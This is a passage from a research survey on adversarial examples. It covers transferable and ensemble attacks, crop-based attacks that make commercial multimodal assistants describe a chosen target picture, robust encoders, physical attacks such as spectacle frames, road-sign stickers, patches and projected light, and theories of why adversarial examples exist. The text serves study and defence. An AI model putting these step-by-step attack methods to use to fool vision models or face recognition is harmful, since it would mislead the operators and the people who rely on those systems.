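Liu and colleagues ran a larger test on ImageNet. They used five networks (three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) and 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly. For each photograph, they hand-picked a target class far from the true one. Perturbations averaging less than 2 brightness steps per pixel fooled the network they were made on but transferred poorly to the others, so the researchers allowed about 23 steps.

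With perturbations of that size, between 61% and 95% of the untargeted images made against one network also fooled another. Images made with a single large gradient step transferred about as often, at 75% to 93%. Transfer was not clearly better between networks of similar design. On ResNet-50, images made against VGG-16 succeeded 83% of the time, and images made against the two other ResNets succeeded 82% and 79% of the time. The test used 100 photographs, so these differences amount to at most four images.

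With existing targeted attacks, however, an image that one network assigned to the target class almost never got the same label from another.

Liu and colleagues' study of the networks' geometry suggests why. The gradients of different networks are nearly at right angles to each other, so a step that raises the target's score on the surrogate may do little for it elsewhere. But the boundaries between classes line up well across networks. A large push out of the source class on one network therefore tends to leave it on another, though not necessarily for the same new class. (Other researchers trace the shared weaknesses to features that separately trained networks have in common.)

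The three-class version of the four-pixel example shows how this can happen. On the original image, the target trails the source by 0.9 and the third class trails it by 0.3. The perturbation (0.3, 0.05, −0.05, −0.3) puts the target 0.2 ahead of the source and the third class 0.1 ahead, so the model classifies the image as the target. Suppose a second model differs only in one weight, so that darkening the fourth pixel raises the target's score half as fast. On this model, the same perturbation puts the third class 0.1 ahead of the source but leaves the target 0.1 behind it. The image still fools the second model, which classifies it as the third class instead of the target.

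The perturbation (0.4, 0.12, −0.12, −0.4), for example, reaches the target on both models. But it requires larger changes, and an attacker who computes scores on only the first model has no reason to look for it.

### Optimising on several models at once

Liu and colleagues' solution was to make each image against several networks together. The survey *Adversarial Examples* gives the objective as

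minimise −log(Σᵢ αᵢ · pᵢ(x′)) + λ · ‖x′ − x‖

where pᵢ is model i's probability for the target class and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. With four equally weighted models, one that is certain of the target brings the average to only 25% if the others give it almost no probability. To lower the loss much further, the attack has to raise the target's probability on the other three. This discourages changes that work on only one network.

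This method was the first to make a large proportion of targeted images transfer with their target labels. Both targeted and untargeted images also fooled Clarifai.com, a commercial classifier whose design and training data the researchers did not know. Clarifai's labels were very different from ImageNet's, so success there could not always mean an exact match with the target label.

*Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) combines several models' logits instead of their probabilities. It also smooths the gradient, so the perturbation depends less on the exact position of each pixel. Images made against four ordinary networks fooled eight defended ones 82% of the time on average, where any wrong label counted as success. Attacks that aim for a chosen class improved partly through trained generators, such as the one by Yang and colleagues.

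### Making a multimodal model describe another picture

Since about 2023, much of the work on targeted transfer has moved to multimodal models, which take a picture and a question and answer in words. These models usually consist of an image encoder, a language model, and a small network that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. An attacker can't inspect the encoder in a commercial product, but can download CLIP and use its image encoder φ as the surrogate. For a target picture xₜ, the basic attack is

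minimise 1 − cos(φ(x + r), φ(xₜ)) subject to ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε

The vector φ(x) is the picture's embedding, and the cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Matching embeddings is similar to Sabour and colleagues' attack on a hidden layer, but the layer to match is the encoder's final output. If a photograph of a dog gets nearly the same embedding as a picture of a fire engine, a model with a similar encoder should describe the photograph as a fire engine.

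An attacker who has only a phrase can replace φ(xₜ) with the phrase's embedding from CLIP's text encoder. However, *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that target pictures worked better than phrases in an earlier attack, AttackVLM.

Li and colleagues studied why such images often failed on commercial models. The perturbations resembled evenly spread noise, with little detail from the target picture. In some of the failures, the models gave vague descriptions, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". These cases made up 6% to 21% of failures on GPT-4o, depending on the attack, and 45% to 76% on Gemini 2.0.

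Their own method, M-Attack, changes the comparison at every step:

1. Crop a random region covering at least half of the altered photograph, and enlarge it to full size.
2. Compare its embedding with that of the target picture, or of a random crop of the target, on three versions of CLIP.
3. Take a small gradient-sign step that raises the average similarity, and clip the perturbation to the budget.

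Because every crop has to resemble the target, recognisable details build up, especially near the centre, where most crops overlap. Without cropping, the altered photograph was more similar to the target on the surrogates but least successful on the commercial models, because the attack had overfitted to changes specific to the surrogates.

Li and colleagues reported that M-Attack had a success rate above 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. They also attacked Claude and Gemini models but did not claim the same rate for them.

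### Why encoders disagree

Different encoders may rely on different parts of a picture. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) compared maps of the regions that mattered most to several models. For each pair of models, they took the most important fifth of each map and divided the area the two selections shared by the total area they covered. The overlap was 0.156 between SigLIP and a large CLIP encoder, 0.095 between SigLIP and a smaller CLIP encoder, and 0.112 between the large CLIP encoder and LLaVA, an open multimodal model. Two random selections of a fifth would score about 0.11, so these models agreed hardly more than they would by chance.

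Regions related to a description of the picture overlapped more with LLaVA's, at 0.223. Zhang and colleagues used these regions for untargeted attacks, but the mismatch they measured is also a problem for targeted ones. The mismatch may help explain why random crops work, since the crops spread the target's features over more of the photograph.

Two other methods are designed to depend less on one encoder's final output. In *SGHA-Attack*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) use an image generator to make many pictures of a target phrase, because a single picture shows only one version of the target. They keep the pictures that CLIP matches best to the phrase and pull the photograph's embedding towards a weighted mixture of those pictures' embeddings. They also match the photograph to the pictures at the encoder's intermediate layers.

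*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRAF-Attack, which chooses intermediate layers whose gradients agree with the overall direction of the attack. It also starts with a coarse version of the target picture and adds detail in two further stages. In tests with 100 pairs of pictures, it succeeded 69% of the time on GPT-5.4. The success rate fell to 36% without the intermediate layers, but only to 68% without the coarse stages.

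### How often it works on commercial models

Wang and colleagues tested eight attacks on 1,000 pairs of pictures, mostly with a limit of 16 brightness steps per pixel. That limit is about ten times the average change that Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack needed for a random ImageNet class. Each commercial model described the altered photograph and the target picture in one sentence each. A language model then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counted as a success. The table includes MPCAttack, the strongest of the earlier methods on most of these models, and adds PRAF-Attack's results at a stricter threshold.

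| Model | M-Attack | MPCAttack | PRAF-Attack | PRAF-Attack, threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.1% | 87.9% | 92.5% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.0% | 38.3% | 60.8% | 17.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.2% | 72.9% | 81.3% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 27.9% | 62.5% | 70.2% | 25.5% |
| Claude 4.6 | 44.2% | 67.1% | 69.2% | 25.0% |
| Claude 4.7 | 52.7% | 72.4% | 76.5% | 30.7% |

The newer GPT and Gemini models resisted more of the images than their predecessors, but Claude 4.7 resisted fewer than Claude 4.6. PRAF-Attack used five surrogates and M-Attack used three, so the choice of surrogates may explain some of PRAF-Attack's lead. The comparison with MPCAttack is fairer because Wang and colleagues followed its choice of surrogates. PRAF-Attack's lead over MPCAttack is large on GPT-5.4 but only about two percentage points on Claude 4.6.

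AnyAttack succeeded on at most 1% of pairs for any of the six. It produces its noise in a single pass through a trained decoder, which is almost instantaneous, whereas PRAF-Attack takes nearly two minutes per image.

### Who judges success

The judge's instructions assign scores of 0.5 to 0.7 to descriptions of the same subject that differ in perspective or miss some details, and 0.3 to 0.5 to descriptions that share only a general theme. The threshold therefore determines whether the model has to name the target's subject for an attack to succeed. The judge receives only the descriptions, both written by the model under attack, so if that model misdescribes the target picture, repeating the mistake counts as a success.

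Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, used a looser threshold of 0.3. On 100 pairs, M-Attack succeeded 96% of the time on GPT-5 and 81% on Gemini-3.5-Flash, much more often than on the recent GPT and Gemini models in Wang and colleagues' test. But it succeeded only 9% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Wang and colleagues reported 44.2% on Claude 4.6. The looser threshold can't explain this lower rate. The two papers also used different samples and worded their requests for descriptions differently, and Wang and colleagues do not specify which Claude 4.6 model they tested. Success rates from different papers are not comparable, even for the same attack.

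Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy had people check 300 of the automatic judgements and found 93.7% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.81. The judge applies the loose standard fairly reliably, but that standard is a poor measure of detail. A second measure, adapted from Li and colleagues, counts how many of three keywords for the target picture appear in the description, either exactly or in meaning. By the similarity score, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's own attack, VISTA, succeeded on 93% of pairs with GPT-5. The description contained at least one keyword in 88% of cases, at least two in 35%, and all three in 19%.

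VISTA covers parts of the photograph, records how a multimodal model's description changes, and concentrates the perturbation where the changes are largest. One version gets these descriptions from an open model, Qwen3-VL, and never queries the model under attack. The other sends the attacked model 121 queries per image. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two versions succeeded 64% and 70% of the time, compared with 20% for the best earlier method in the test. Letting Claude reason at length before answering made little difference, and the success rate was 60%. On GPT-5, the version without queries succeeded 93% of the time, slightly less often than M-Attack at 96%.

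The guidance from descriptions helped mostly on Claude. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy removed it from the version with queries, success fell from 70% to 19% on Claude, but only from 85% to 83% on Gemini. The share of Gemini's descriptions with at least two keywords rose from 29% to 55%, so the guidance seems to have made those descriptions less specific.

### What a robust image encoder changes

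All of these attacks enter through the image encoder, so an encoder that resists perturbations should protect the language model behind it. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested this on LLaVA in the white-box setting. With the whole model available, the attacker can aim at an exact caption by minimising

−Σₖ log P(wₖ | earlier words, x + r, question)

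where wₖ is the k-th word (or part of a word) of the target caption. The researchers tried three captions on each of 25 photographs, with 10,000 steps per attack. When LLaVA used the ordinary CLIP encoder, nearly every attack succeeded at limits of both 4 and 8 brightness steps.

One existing remedy, FARE, retrains CLIP on adversarial images while keeping its embeddings close to the original ones, so the new encoder can replace the old one without retraining the language model. FARE gave some protection at a limit of 4 steps, but most attacks succeeded at 8. Malik and colleagues argue that staying close to CLIP's embeddings limits how robust the encoder can become. They instead trained LLaVA around an encoder that had learned from adversarial versions of a very large collection of captioned web pictures. This version largely resisted the targeted attacks at both limits.

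The table shows how much performance drops on ordinary pictures and how much it improves against a strong untargeted attack at 8 steps. The caption score, CIDEr, measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, no attack | Captions, attacked | Answers correct, no attack | Answers correct, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
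| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Robust from web pictures | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| The same, plus adversarial training of LLaVA | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

The robust encoder lost little on ordinary pictures, but under attack LLaVA still answered only about half as many questions correctly as before. Adversarial training of LLaVA helped only when the model already had a robust encoder. With ordinary CLIP, the training cut the caption score on unaltered pictures to 54.8 and left the score under attack at zero.

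These white-box attacks are harder to resist than transferred images of the same size, because the attacker can use LLaVA's own gradients. But the tests on commercial models used a limit of 16 steps, twice the largest in this comparison. The companies also don't disclose which image encoders they use, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-5.4 resisted more images than GPT-4o because its encoder is more robust or because it differs more from CLIP.

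## Do adversarial images still work when printed or built as objects?

In the experiments so far, including those on commercial multimodal models, the attacker gave the model an image file. Many systems get their images from a camera instead, and the attacker can only change what is in front of it.

### What a camera changes

A printer can't reproduce every colour, and lighting changes how the printed colours look. A pattern seen at an angle looks squeezed and shifted. When the camera is further away, each pixel covers more of the object and averages neighbouring parts of the pattern, and blur has a similar effect.

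Fine patterns weaken the most. In the four-pixel example, the sign step raises pixels 1 and 3 and lowers pixels 2 and 4 by the same amount. If the camera moves back until pixels 1 and 2 merge into one and pixels 3 and 4 into another, the changes cancel out.

Kurakin and colleagues applied such distortions one at a time to adversarial versions of 1,000 ImageNet images. Changing the brightness or contrast restored the correct classification for fewer than 5% of the untargeted images and fewer than 20% of those aimed at the least likely class. Blur, noise and JPEG compression reversed far more of the errors, up to 80% or 90% of those from iterative attacks.

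### Printed photographs

In their main experiment, they printed ordinary and altered pictures on an office printer and photographed the pages in normal indoor light with a handheld phone pointed roughly straight at the paper. Codes in the corners let a program straighten each photo and cut out the pictures for Inception v3 to classify. The destruction rate is the share of successful adversarial images that the classifier labels correctly after this process. The table shows results for 102 random images per attack, with changes limited to 16 brightness steps.

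| Attack | Accuracy on files | Accuracy on photos | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient-sign step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Iterative, untargeted | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

The targeted attack was the most effective on image files but the least effective on printed images. Its destruction rate rose to 87.5% when the test used only images that had fooled the classifier with at least 80% confidence. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks rely on finely matched pixel changes, which printing and photographing disturb. They again counted any wrong label as an error, not only the target class.

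The one-step attack did worse in a later test, reported in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024). The classifier correctly labelled printed images made with either that attack or ordinary projected gradient descent. Both attacks became effective when they computed the loss from the classifier's outputs on photographs of the prints, reducing accuracy to zero in many cases. The test used only six images, so it doesn't show how often unmodified attacks fail in general.

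### Spectacle frames

In *Accessorize to a crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) designed their attack for printing from the start. They printed patterns on spectacle frames that let the wearer avoid recognition or impersonate a chosen person. According to *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020), the frames covered about 6.5% of the face image. The attack started with a plain colour and adjusted it by gradient descent, favouring smooth patterns that would still work when the head moved slightly.

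It also penalised colours that the printer couldn't produce. For every colour c in the pattern, the non-printability score multiplies its distances from all the printable colours p, and then adds up the results:

NPS = Σ_c Π_p |c − p|

If a printer can produce only the grey levels 0.1 and 0.8, a pixel at 0.8 scores zero and a pixel at 0.5 scores 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12.

Boing Boing (2016) reported that the face-recognition system identified a man wearing one pair of the glasses as the actress Milla Jovovich with 87.87% accuracy. The survey *Adversarial Examples* notes that impersonation worked better for some targets than for others. The conditions were also easier than on a street, since the attacker faced the camera at close range and the lighting varied little.

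### The moving-camera objection

As a car approaches a sign, its camera captures the sign from many distances and angles. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that these changes in view would defeat existing attacks. They altered pictures of stop signs to fool YOLO, a detector that finds and labels objects in a scene. For the gradient-sign attacks, they allowed large changes of up to 51 brightness steps. They then printed the signs and photographed them from two distances.

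At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered signs and 29% of those altered by an iterative attack. At 1.5 metres, it detected 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of the altered ones, so the attack had almost no effect. In a driving test with printed signs fixed to a real stop sign, YOLO classified one altered sign as a sports ball in two video frames and as a stop sign in the rest. Lu and colleagues concluded that a car could still recognise the sign by taking a majority vote over many frames.

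The attack did not always weaken with distance. For signs made with the one-step method against a traffic-sign classifier, the detection rate fell from 47% at 0.5 metres to 7% at 1.5 metres, while the rate for unaltered signs fell from 67% to 30%. The researchers attribute this to the attack's coarser patterns, which show up better from further away. They computed all their attacks for a single view and left open whether someone could make an image that works from most views.

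### Expectation over transformation

A reply came within days. Athalye (2017), in *Robust adversarial inputs*, agreed that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile. Enlarging one by a factor of just 1.002 was enough for a cat altered to look like a desktop computer to the classifier to become a "tabby" again. But an attacker can include such changes in the optimisation. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, called this expectation over transformation:

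maximise E[log pₜ(v(x′))] − λ · E[d(v(x′), v(x))]

Here v is a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change of lighting, and v(x′) is the image that reaches the classifier. The average E is over all the transformations the attacker expects, pₜ is the target's probability, and d measures how different the altered and original versions look in the same view. For a solid object, x′ is the pattern on its surface and v includes drawing the object from some angle. One optimisation step goes as follows:

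1. Draw a batch of random views. Athalye and colleagues used 40, at least 8 of them new at each step.
2. Draw the object with its current pattern in each view, and run the pictures through the classifier.
3. Compute the gradient of the objective with respect to the pattern. Each pixel in a picture is a weighted sum of pattern pixels plus a constant, so the gradient passes back through those weights.
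4. Average the gradients, move the pattern a little in that direction, and clip any impossible colours.

In the four-pixel example, suppose the camera sometimes shifts the image one pixel to the right, with the last pixel moving to the front, and the target trails the source by 0.9 in both positions. The original sign step raises the target's relative score by 6e in one position and lowers it by 6e in the other. The gradients for the two views are (2, −1, 1, −2) and (−1, 1, −2, 2), which average to (0.5, 0, −0.5, 0). Raising pixel 1 and lowering pixel 3 by e increases the target's relative score in both positions, but only by e. The classes therefore tie when these pixels change by 0.9, whereas a change of 0.15 per pixel was enough for the original position alone. Athalye and colleagues likewise found that a wider range of views generally requires a larger perturbation.

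Inception v3 classified 1,000 altered ImageNet pictures as their randomly chosen target classes in 96.4% of random views on average. For 200 simulated objects, the average was 83.4%. The researchers then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball, each with a randomly chosen target, and photographed each 100 times from many sides. Inception v3 always classified the unaltered prints correctly.

| Object | Target class | Classified as target | Other wrong class | Correct |
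|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | Rifle | 82 | 16 | 2 |
| Baseball | Espresso | 59 | 31 | 10 |

Many of the other wrong labels were close to the target, such as "revolver" for the turtle. The experiment is stronger evidence against the objection about angles than against the one about distance. In the simulated views, the furthest camera was only 1.2 times as far away as the nearest, a much smaller range than a car covers as it approaches a sign.

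### Stickers on road signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, tested longer distances and real signs. They minimised

λ · ‖M · r‖ + NPS + E[lossₜ(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · r))]

where M is a mask that confines the perturbation r to chosen parts of the sign. The average covers pictures xᵢ of the sign under different conditions, and Tᵢ turns and stretches the perturbation to match each picture. Some of these pictures were real photographs, because simulated changes can miss physical effects. To place the mask, the researchers first looked for a sparse perturbation over the whole sign, which showed where changes had most effect. They then shaped the stickers to look like graffiti or abstract art.

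The stationary tests used 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet. For the driving tests, the researchers started recording about 250 feet away, drove at up to 20 miles an hour and classified every tenth frame. The table shows how often a stop sign was classified as the chosen speed limit, which was 45 for the first classifier and 80 for the second.

| Alteration | Classifier trained on | Stationary | Driving |
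|---|---|---|---|
| Full poster | US signs | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti stickers | US signs | 66.7% | not reported |
| Abstract stickers | US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract stickers | German signs, US stop signs | 80% | 87.5% |

However, Eykholt and colleagues cropped each picture to the sign by hand before classifying it. With partly random crops, the targeted success rate of the abstract stickers fell to 70% on the first classifier and 60% on the second.

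### From classifiers to detectors

In a second reply, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran Eykholt and colleagues' videos through two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues argued that careful cropping and resizing remove most of the effects of distance and angle. A detector has to find the sign itself and rarely places its box exactly, so the pattern must also work off-centre.

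That criticism of the cropping is sound, and the random crops support it. The stickers' failure to fool YOLO and Faster R-CNN is weaker evidence that detectors are hard to attack, because the stickers were designed to fool different networks. Lu and colleagues said only that nobody had yet shown a physical object that could fool a detector. By December 2017 they had made such objects themselves, using large perturbations, and described them in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*.

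In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) adapted expectation over transformation to Faster R-CNN, a detector that proposes many overlapping regions and classifies each one. Their attack lowers the average target loss over all those regions, with a stop sign placed on random backgrounds at random sizes and angles. They changed only the sign's red area to keep it readable. In indoor photographs taken from 5 to 40 feet away, the most conspicuous version made "person" the detector's top answer 87% of the time. They also report that their signs consistently fooled the detector in videos taken from a moving car.

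*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) describes an attack that makes detectors miss stop signs. In a laboratory video, YOLO v2 missed the altered signs in more than 85% of frames. A poster designed for YOLO v2 also fooled Faster R-CNN in 85.9% of frames indoors, but only 40.2% outdoors. A majority vote over the outdoor frames would therefore still have detected the sign, which gives some support to Lu and colleagues' earlier argument in the case of transferred attacks. However, ShapeShifter's results show that majority voting is not a general defence.

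### A patch for any scene

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, removed the need to alter the object at all. Their attack optimises a sticker p to maximise

E[log pₜ(A(p, x, l, v))]

where A applies a random transformation v to the sticker and pastes it onto a random photograph x at a random location l. Because the average includes the photographs, the attacker doesn't need to know the scene in advance. The sticker has no perturbation budget and replaces whatever it covers.

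VGG16 classified a photograph of a table with a banana on it as "banana" with 97% confidence. After Brown and colleagues placed a printed sticker on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. They think the attack works because ImageNet classifiers must give one label to pictures that may contain several things, so they learn to label the most prominent one, and the sticker is more prominent to the network than a real object. A picture of a real toaster was much less effective than the sticker. By the same reasoning, they expected an object detector to label the sticker as a toaster and still find the banana.

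The sticker was trained on five networks together, including VGG16. On a phone app it had not been trained on, it worked only some of the time, and only when it filled a large part of the picture. The printer's colours had not been corrected for, which may have contributed. A sticker can also go on the camera instead of in the scene. In *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), a pattern of dots on the lens affects everything the camera sees.

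### Commercial systems and real attacks

Light projected onto a person's face can make a commercial face recognition system mistake them for a chosen target. In *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2020), researchers projected patterns of light onto the faces of 25 people to make them pass for the actor Rowan Atkinson. With access to the models, 23 people succeeded against FaceNet and 21 against SphereFace, two published systems. Against a commercial system whose internals the researchers could not inspect, 15 succeeded. However, a projector aimed at someone's face would be hard to hide at a staffed checkpoint.

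A car may combine many frames before it acts, so the share of frames it misreads is a poor guide to what it will do. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) examines the effect of attacks on the whole driving system, and *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) examines commercial sign readers. *AdvScene* (2026) proposes testing a patch as a passing vehicle would see it, keeping the patch fixed while changing the distance, viewing angle, camera position and surroundings. It summarises the attack's performance across those conditions as an "operational envelope".

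In all these experiments the attackers were researchers, usually with full access to the model and time to adjust the object. Their success rates show what such an attacker can achieve, but don't show that anyone has used an adversarial object to commit a crime or cause an accident.

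## Why do adversarial examples exist?

Szegedy and colleagues offered only an analogy to explain adversarial examples. They suggested that such images are too improbable to turn up in a test set but lie close to every ordinary image, much as rational numbers lie close to every real number. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turn the analogy into a classifier that labels a number "positive" if it is a positive irrational or a negative rational, and "negative" otherwise. A number drawn at random is almost certainly irrational, so the classifier is practically always right, yet errors lie arbitrarily close to every number. The analogy doesn't explain why training would give a network such a strange rule.

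Later explanations differ on whether the problem lies in the model, the training data or the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, so they imply different solutions.

### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that no strange rule is needed. If a linear score has n inputs with weights of average size m, and an attacker moves each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score changes by

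ε · m · n

The change grows with the number of inputs, although no single input moves by more than ε.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. Suppose every weight is +0.01 or −0.01 and every input changes by one brightness step, or 1/255. If all the changes match the signs of the weights, the score rises by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by only √150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 0.015. If the score is the target class's lead over one other class, a rise of 5.9 is enough to raise the target's probability from 5% to 95%. For an MNIST digit, which has 784 inputs, the same aligned change would raise the score by only 0.03.

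This explains why a single gradient step can do much more harm than random noise. It also suggests that errors transfer because models that learn similar weights will share them. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that designers choose components such as ReLUs because near-linear networks are easy to train, so ease of training may conflict with resistance to attack. A deep network could in principle represent a function that resists small changes, but ordinary training doesn't optimize for that resistance.

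Tanay and Griffin raise three objections. The first is that the score is also a sum over n inputs, so it can grow as fast as the attacker's change to it. They enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear support vector machine on each version. Making the classifier mislabel 99% of the digits took an L2 change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both amount to about 0.16 per pixel, so an image with 50 times as many inputs was no easier to attack.

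That result depends on how the images were enlarged. Interpolation filled in the new pixels, so these mostly repeated their neighbours, and the evidence for the correct class grew along with the attack. More inputs would help an attacker if each one instead added a little evidence that was mostly hidden by noise.

Their second objection uses a linear classifier without adversarial examples as a counterexample. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the left half, so an attacker can change its output only by turning the right half from black towards white, which people would also see. The images have 10,000 pixels, so linear behaviour in many dimensions is not enough by itself to produce adversarial examples.

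The third objection is that the perturbations look different. Those that fool a linear classifier on MNIST are easy to see and resemble the average 3 minus the average 7, while those that fool GoogLeNet on ImageNet are invisible and look like noise. Small changes add up in the way Goodfellow and colleagues describe, but their argument doesn't predict which classifiers will be vulnerable or how small the changes can be.

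### A boundary that tilts towards the data

Tanay and Griffin's explanation starts from the fact that photographs occupy only a thin part of the space of possible images. Training determines where the boundary between two classes crosses that part, but may barely constrain the angle at which it crosses.

Suppose a classifier uses two measurements of an image. The first is −1 for one class and +1 for the other, and the second is typically within 0.001 of zero. One rule labels the image by the sign of the first measurement. Another adds 100 times the second measurement to the first and uses the sign of the sum. On ordinary images the added term is at most about 0.1, so both rules give the same labels. An attacker has to change the first measurement by 1 to defeat the first rule, but can defeat the second rule by changing the second measurement by just over 0.01.

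Tanay and Griffin measure the strength of adversarial examples for a linear classifier by the angle between its weights and those of a nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each image to the class with the closer average image. The larger the angle, the smaller the changes that can fool the classifier. In one of their examples, the variance of the data is 1 in one direction and one millionth in another, and tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the labels of only 0.2% of the images.

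Some tilting improves accuracy, because a direction with little variance can still carry information about the class. Other tilting comes from overfitting and doesn't improve accuracy. In experiments with support vector machines, strong regularisation (a penalty that favours simpler classifiers) reduced the angle to zero, while very weak regularisation produced strong adversarial examples.

This account fits the observation that images near a boundary can still withstand random noise, which rarely points straight at the boundary. But the mathematics covers only linear classifiers. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (Kim, Seo and Jeon, 2019) extends the idea to deep networks by conjecturing that adversarial training removes the tilt along directions of low variance. The account also places adversarial examples outside the region of ordinary data, but they can occur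 inside it too.

### Errors close to almost every point

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, used data whose geometry they knew exactly. Each point lay on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier had to identify which sphere. Their attack moved points along their own sphere, so every altered point was still an ordinary member of its class.

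"Adversarial Spheres" trained a ReLU network on 50 million points from two concentric spheres, and the network made no errors on 20 million random test points. An adversarial attack still found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues proved that a classifier with a small error rate μ on the inner sphere must have errors close to most points. In n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error can be at most about

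Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, the limit is 2.33 / 22.4, or 0.10. With one error in 10 million, it is 0.23. Making errors 100,000 times rarer therefore only slightly more than doubles the distance.

The best way to keep errors away from other points is to gather them in a cap around one pole. On a globe, a cap with 1% of the surface reaches down to a latitude of about 78 degrees. In 500 dimensions, the equivalent cap reaches down to about 6 degrees, and nearly all the other points are close to the equator too. In the networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained, errors were almost as far from other points as they would be in such a cap, so the networks could have become much more robust on this data only by making far fewer errors.

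The theorem doesn't apply to a classifier that makes no errors, and such a classifier is possible for the spheres. A simpler network, which squares weighted sums of its inputs instead of applying ReLUs, learned a perfect boundary from 50 million points. When it trained on one million, its estimated error rate was below one in ten billion, but well over half of the 500 numbers that define its boundary were outside the correct range. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that produces a nearly perfect and robust classifier for the spheres from a modest amount of data.

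Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved limits for images with pixel values between 0 and 1 that hold for any classifier. Take a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of all possible images. With at least the following probability, a random member of that class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of ε:

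1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

Here U is the class's highest density, relative to an even spread over all possible images. If the class is spread evenly, U is 1, and a change of size 1 is enough for 99.97% of its members.

Real classes are far from evenly spread. If a class of MNIST-sized images is confined to the darker half of the range for every pixel, U is at least 2⁷⁸⁴, and the theorem guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 9.3. That is more than five times the average change that Carlini and Wagner needed to reach a random target on MNIST. Classes of real photographs are probably even more concentrated.

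Shafahi and colleagues accept this limit. They give an example of an image class in which dimension and robustness aren't fundamentally connected, and conclude that the distribution of the data matters more than the number of dimensions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, also says that high-dimensional geometry probably doesn't explain practical cases by itself.

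Researchers have learned more about networks than about images from related mathematics. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that adversarial examples exist for ReLU convolutional networks with random weights, at any fixed depth. This supports Sabour and colleagues' suspicion that some of the vulnerability comes from a network's design rather than its training.

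### Too little data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a case where a robust classifier exists but is harder to learn than an accurate one. Each class is a cloud of points around its own average. If y is the label, +1 or −1, a point is

x = y · θ + random noise

where θ is an unknown list of d numbers. In the regime they studied, a single training example is enough for high accuracy on unaltered points. Under an L-infinity attack, the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as √d, according to the lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023).

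To see why, let d be 10,000, every entry of θ be +1 or −1, and the noise in each entry have a standard deviation of 5. The learner uses its estimate of θ as the weights of a linear classifier.

With one training example, each weight is far off, but the errors largely cancel when the classifier adds up 10,000 entries. On a new point, the score for the correct class averages 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can move each entry by 0.5 can use every weight to lower the score, including the errors in the weights. The weights average about 4.1 in absolute value, so the attack lowers the score by about 20,000 and nearly always succeeds.

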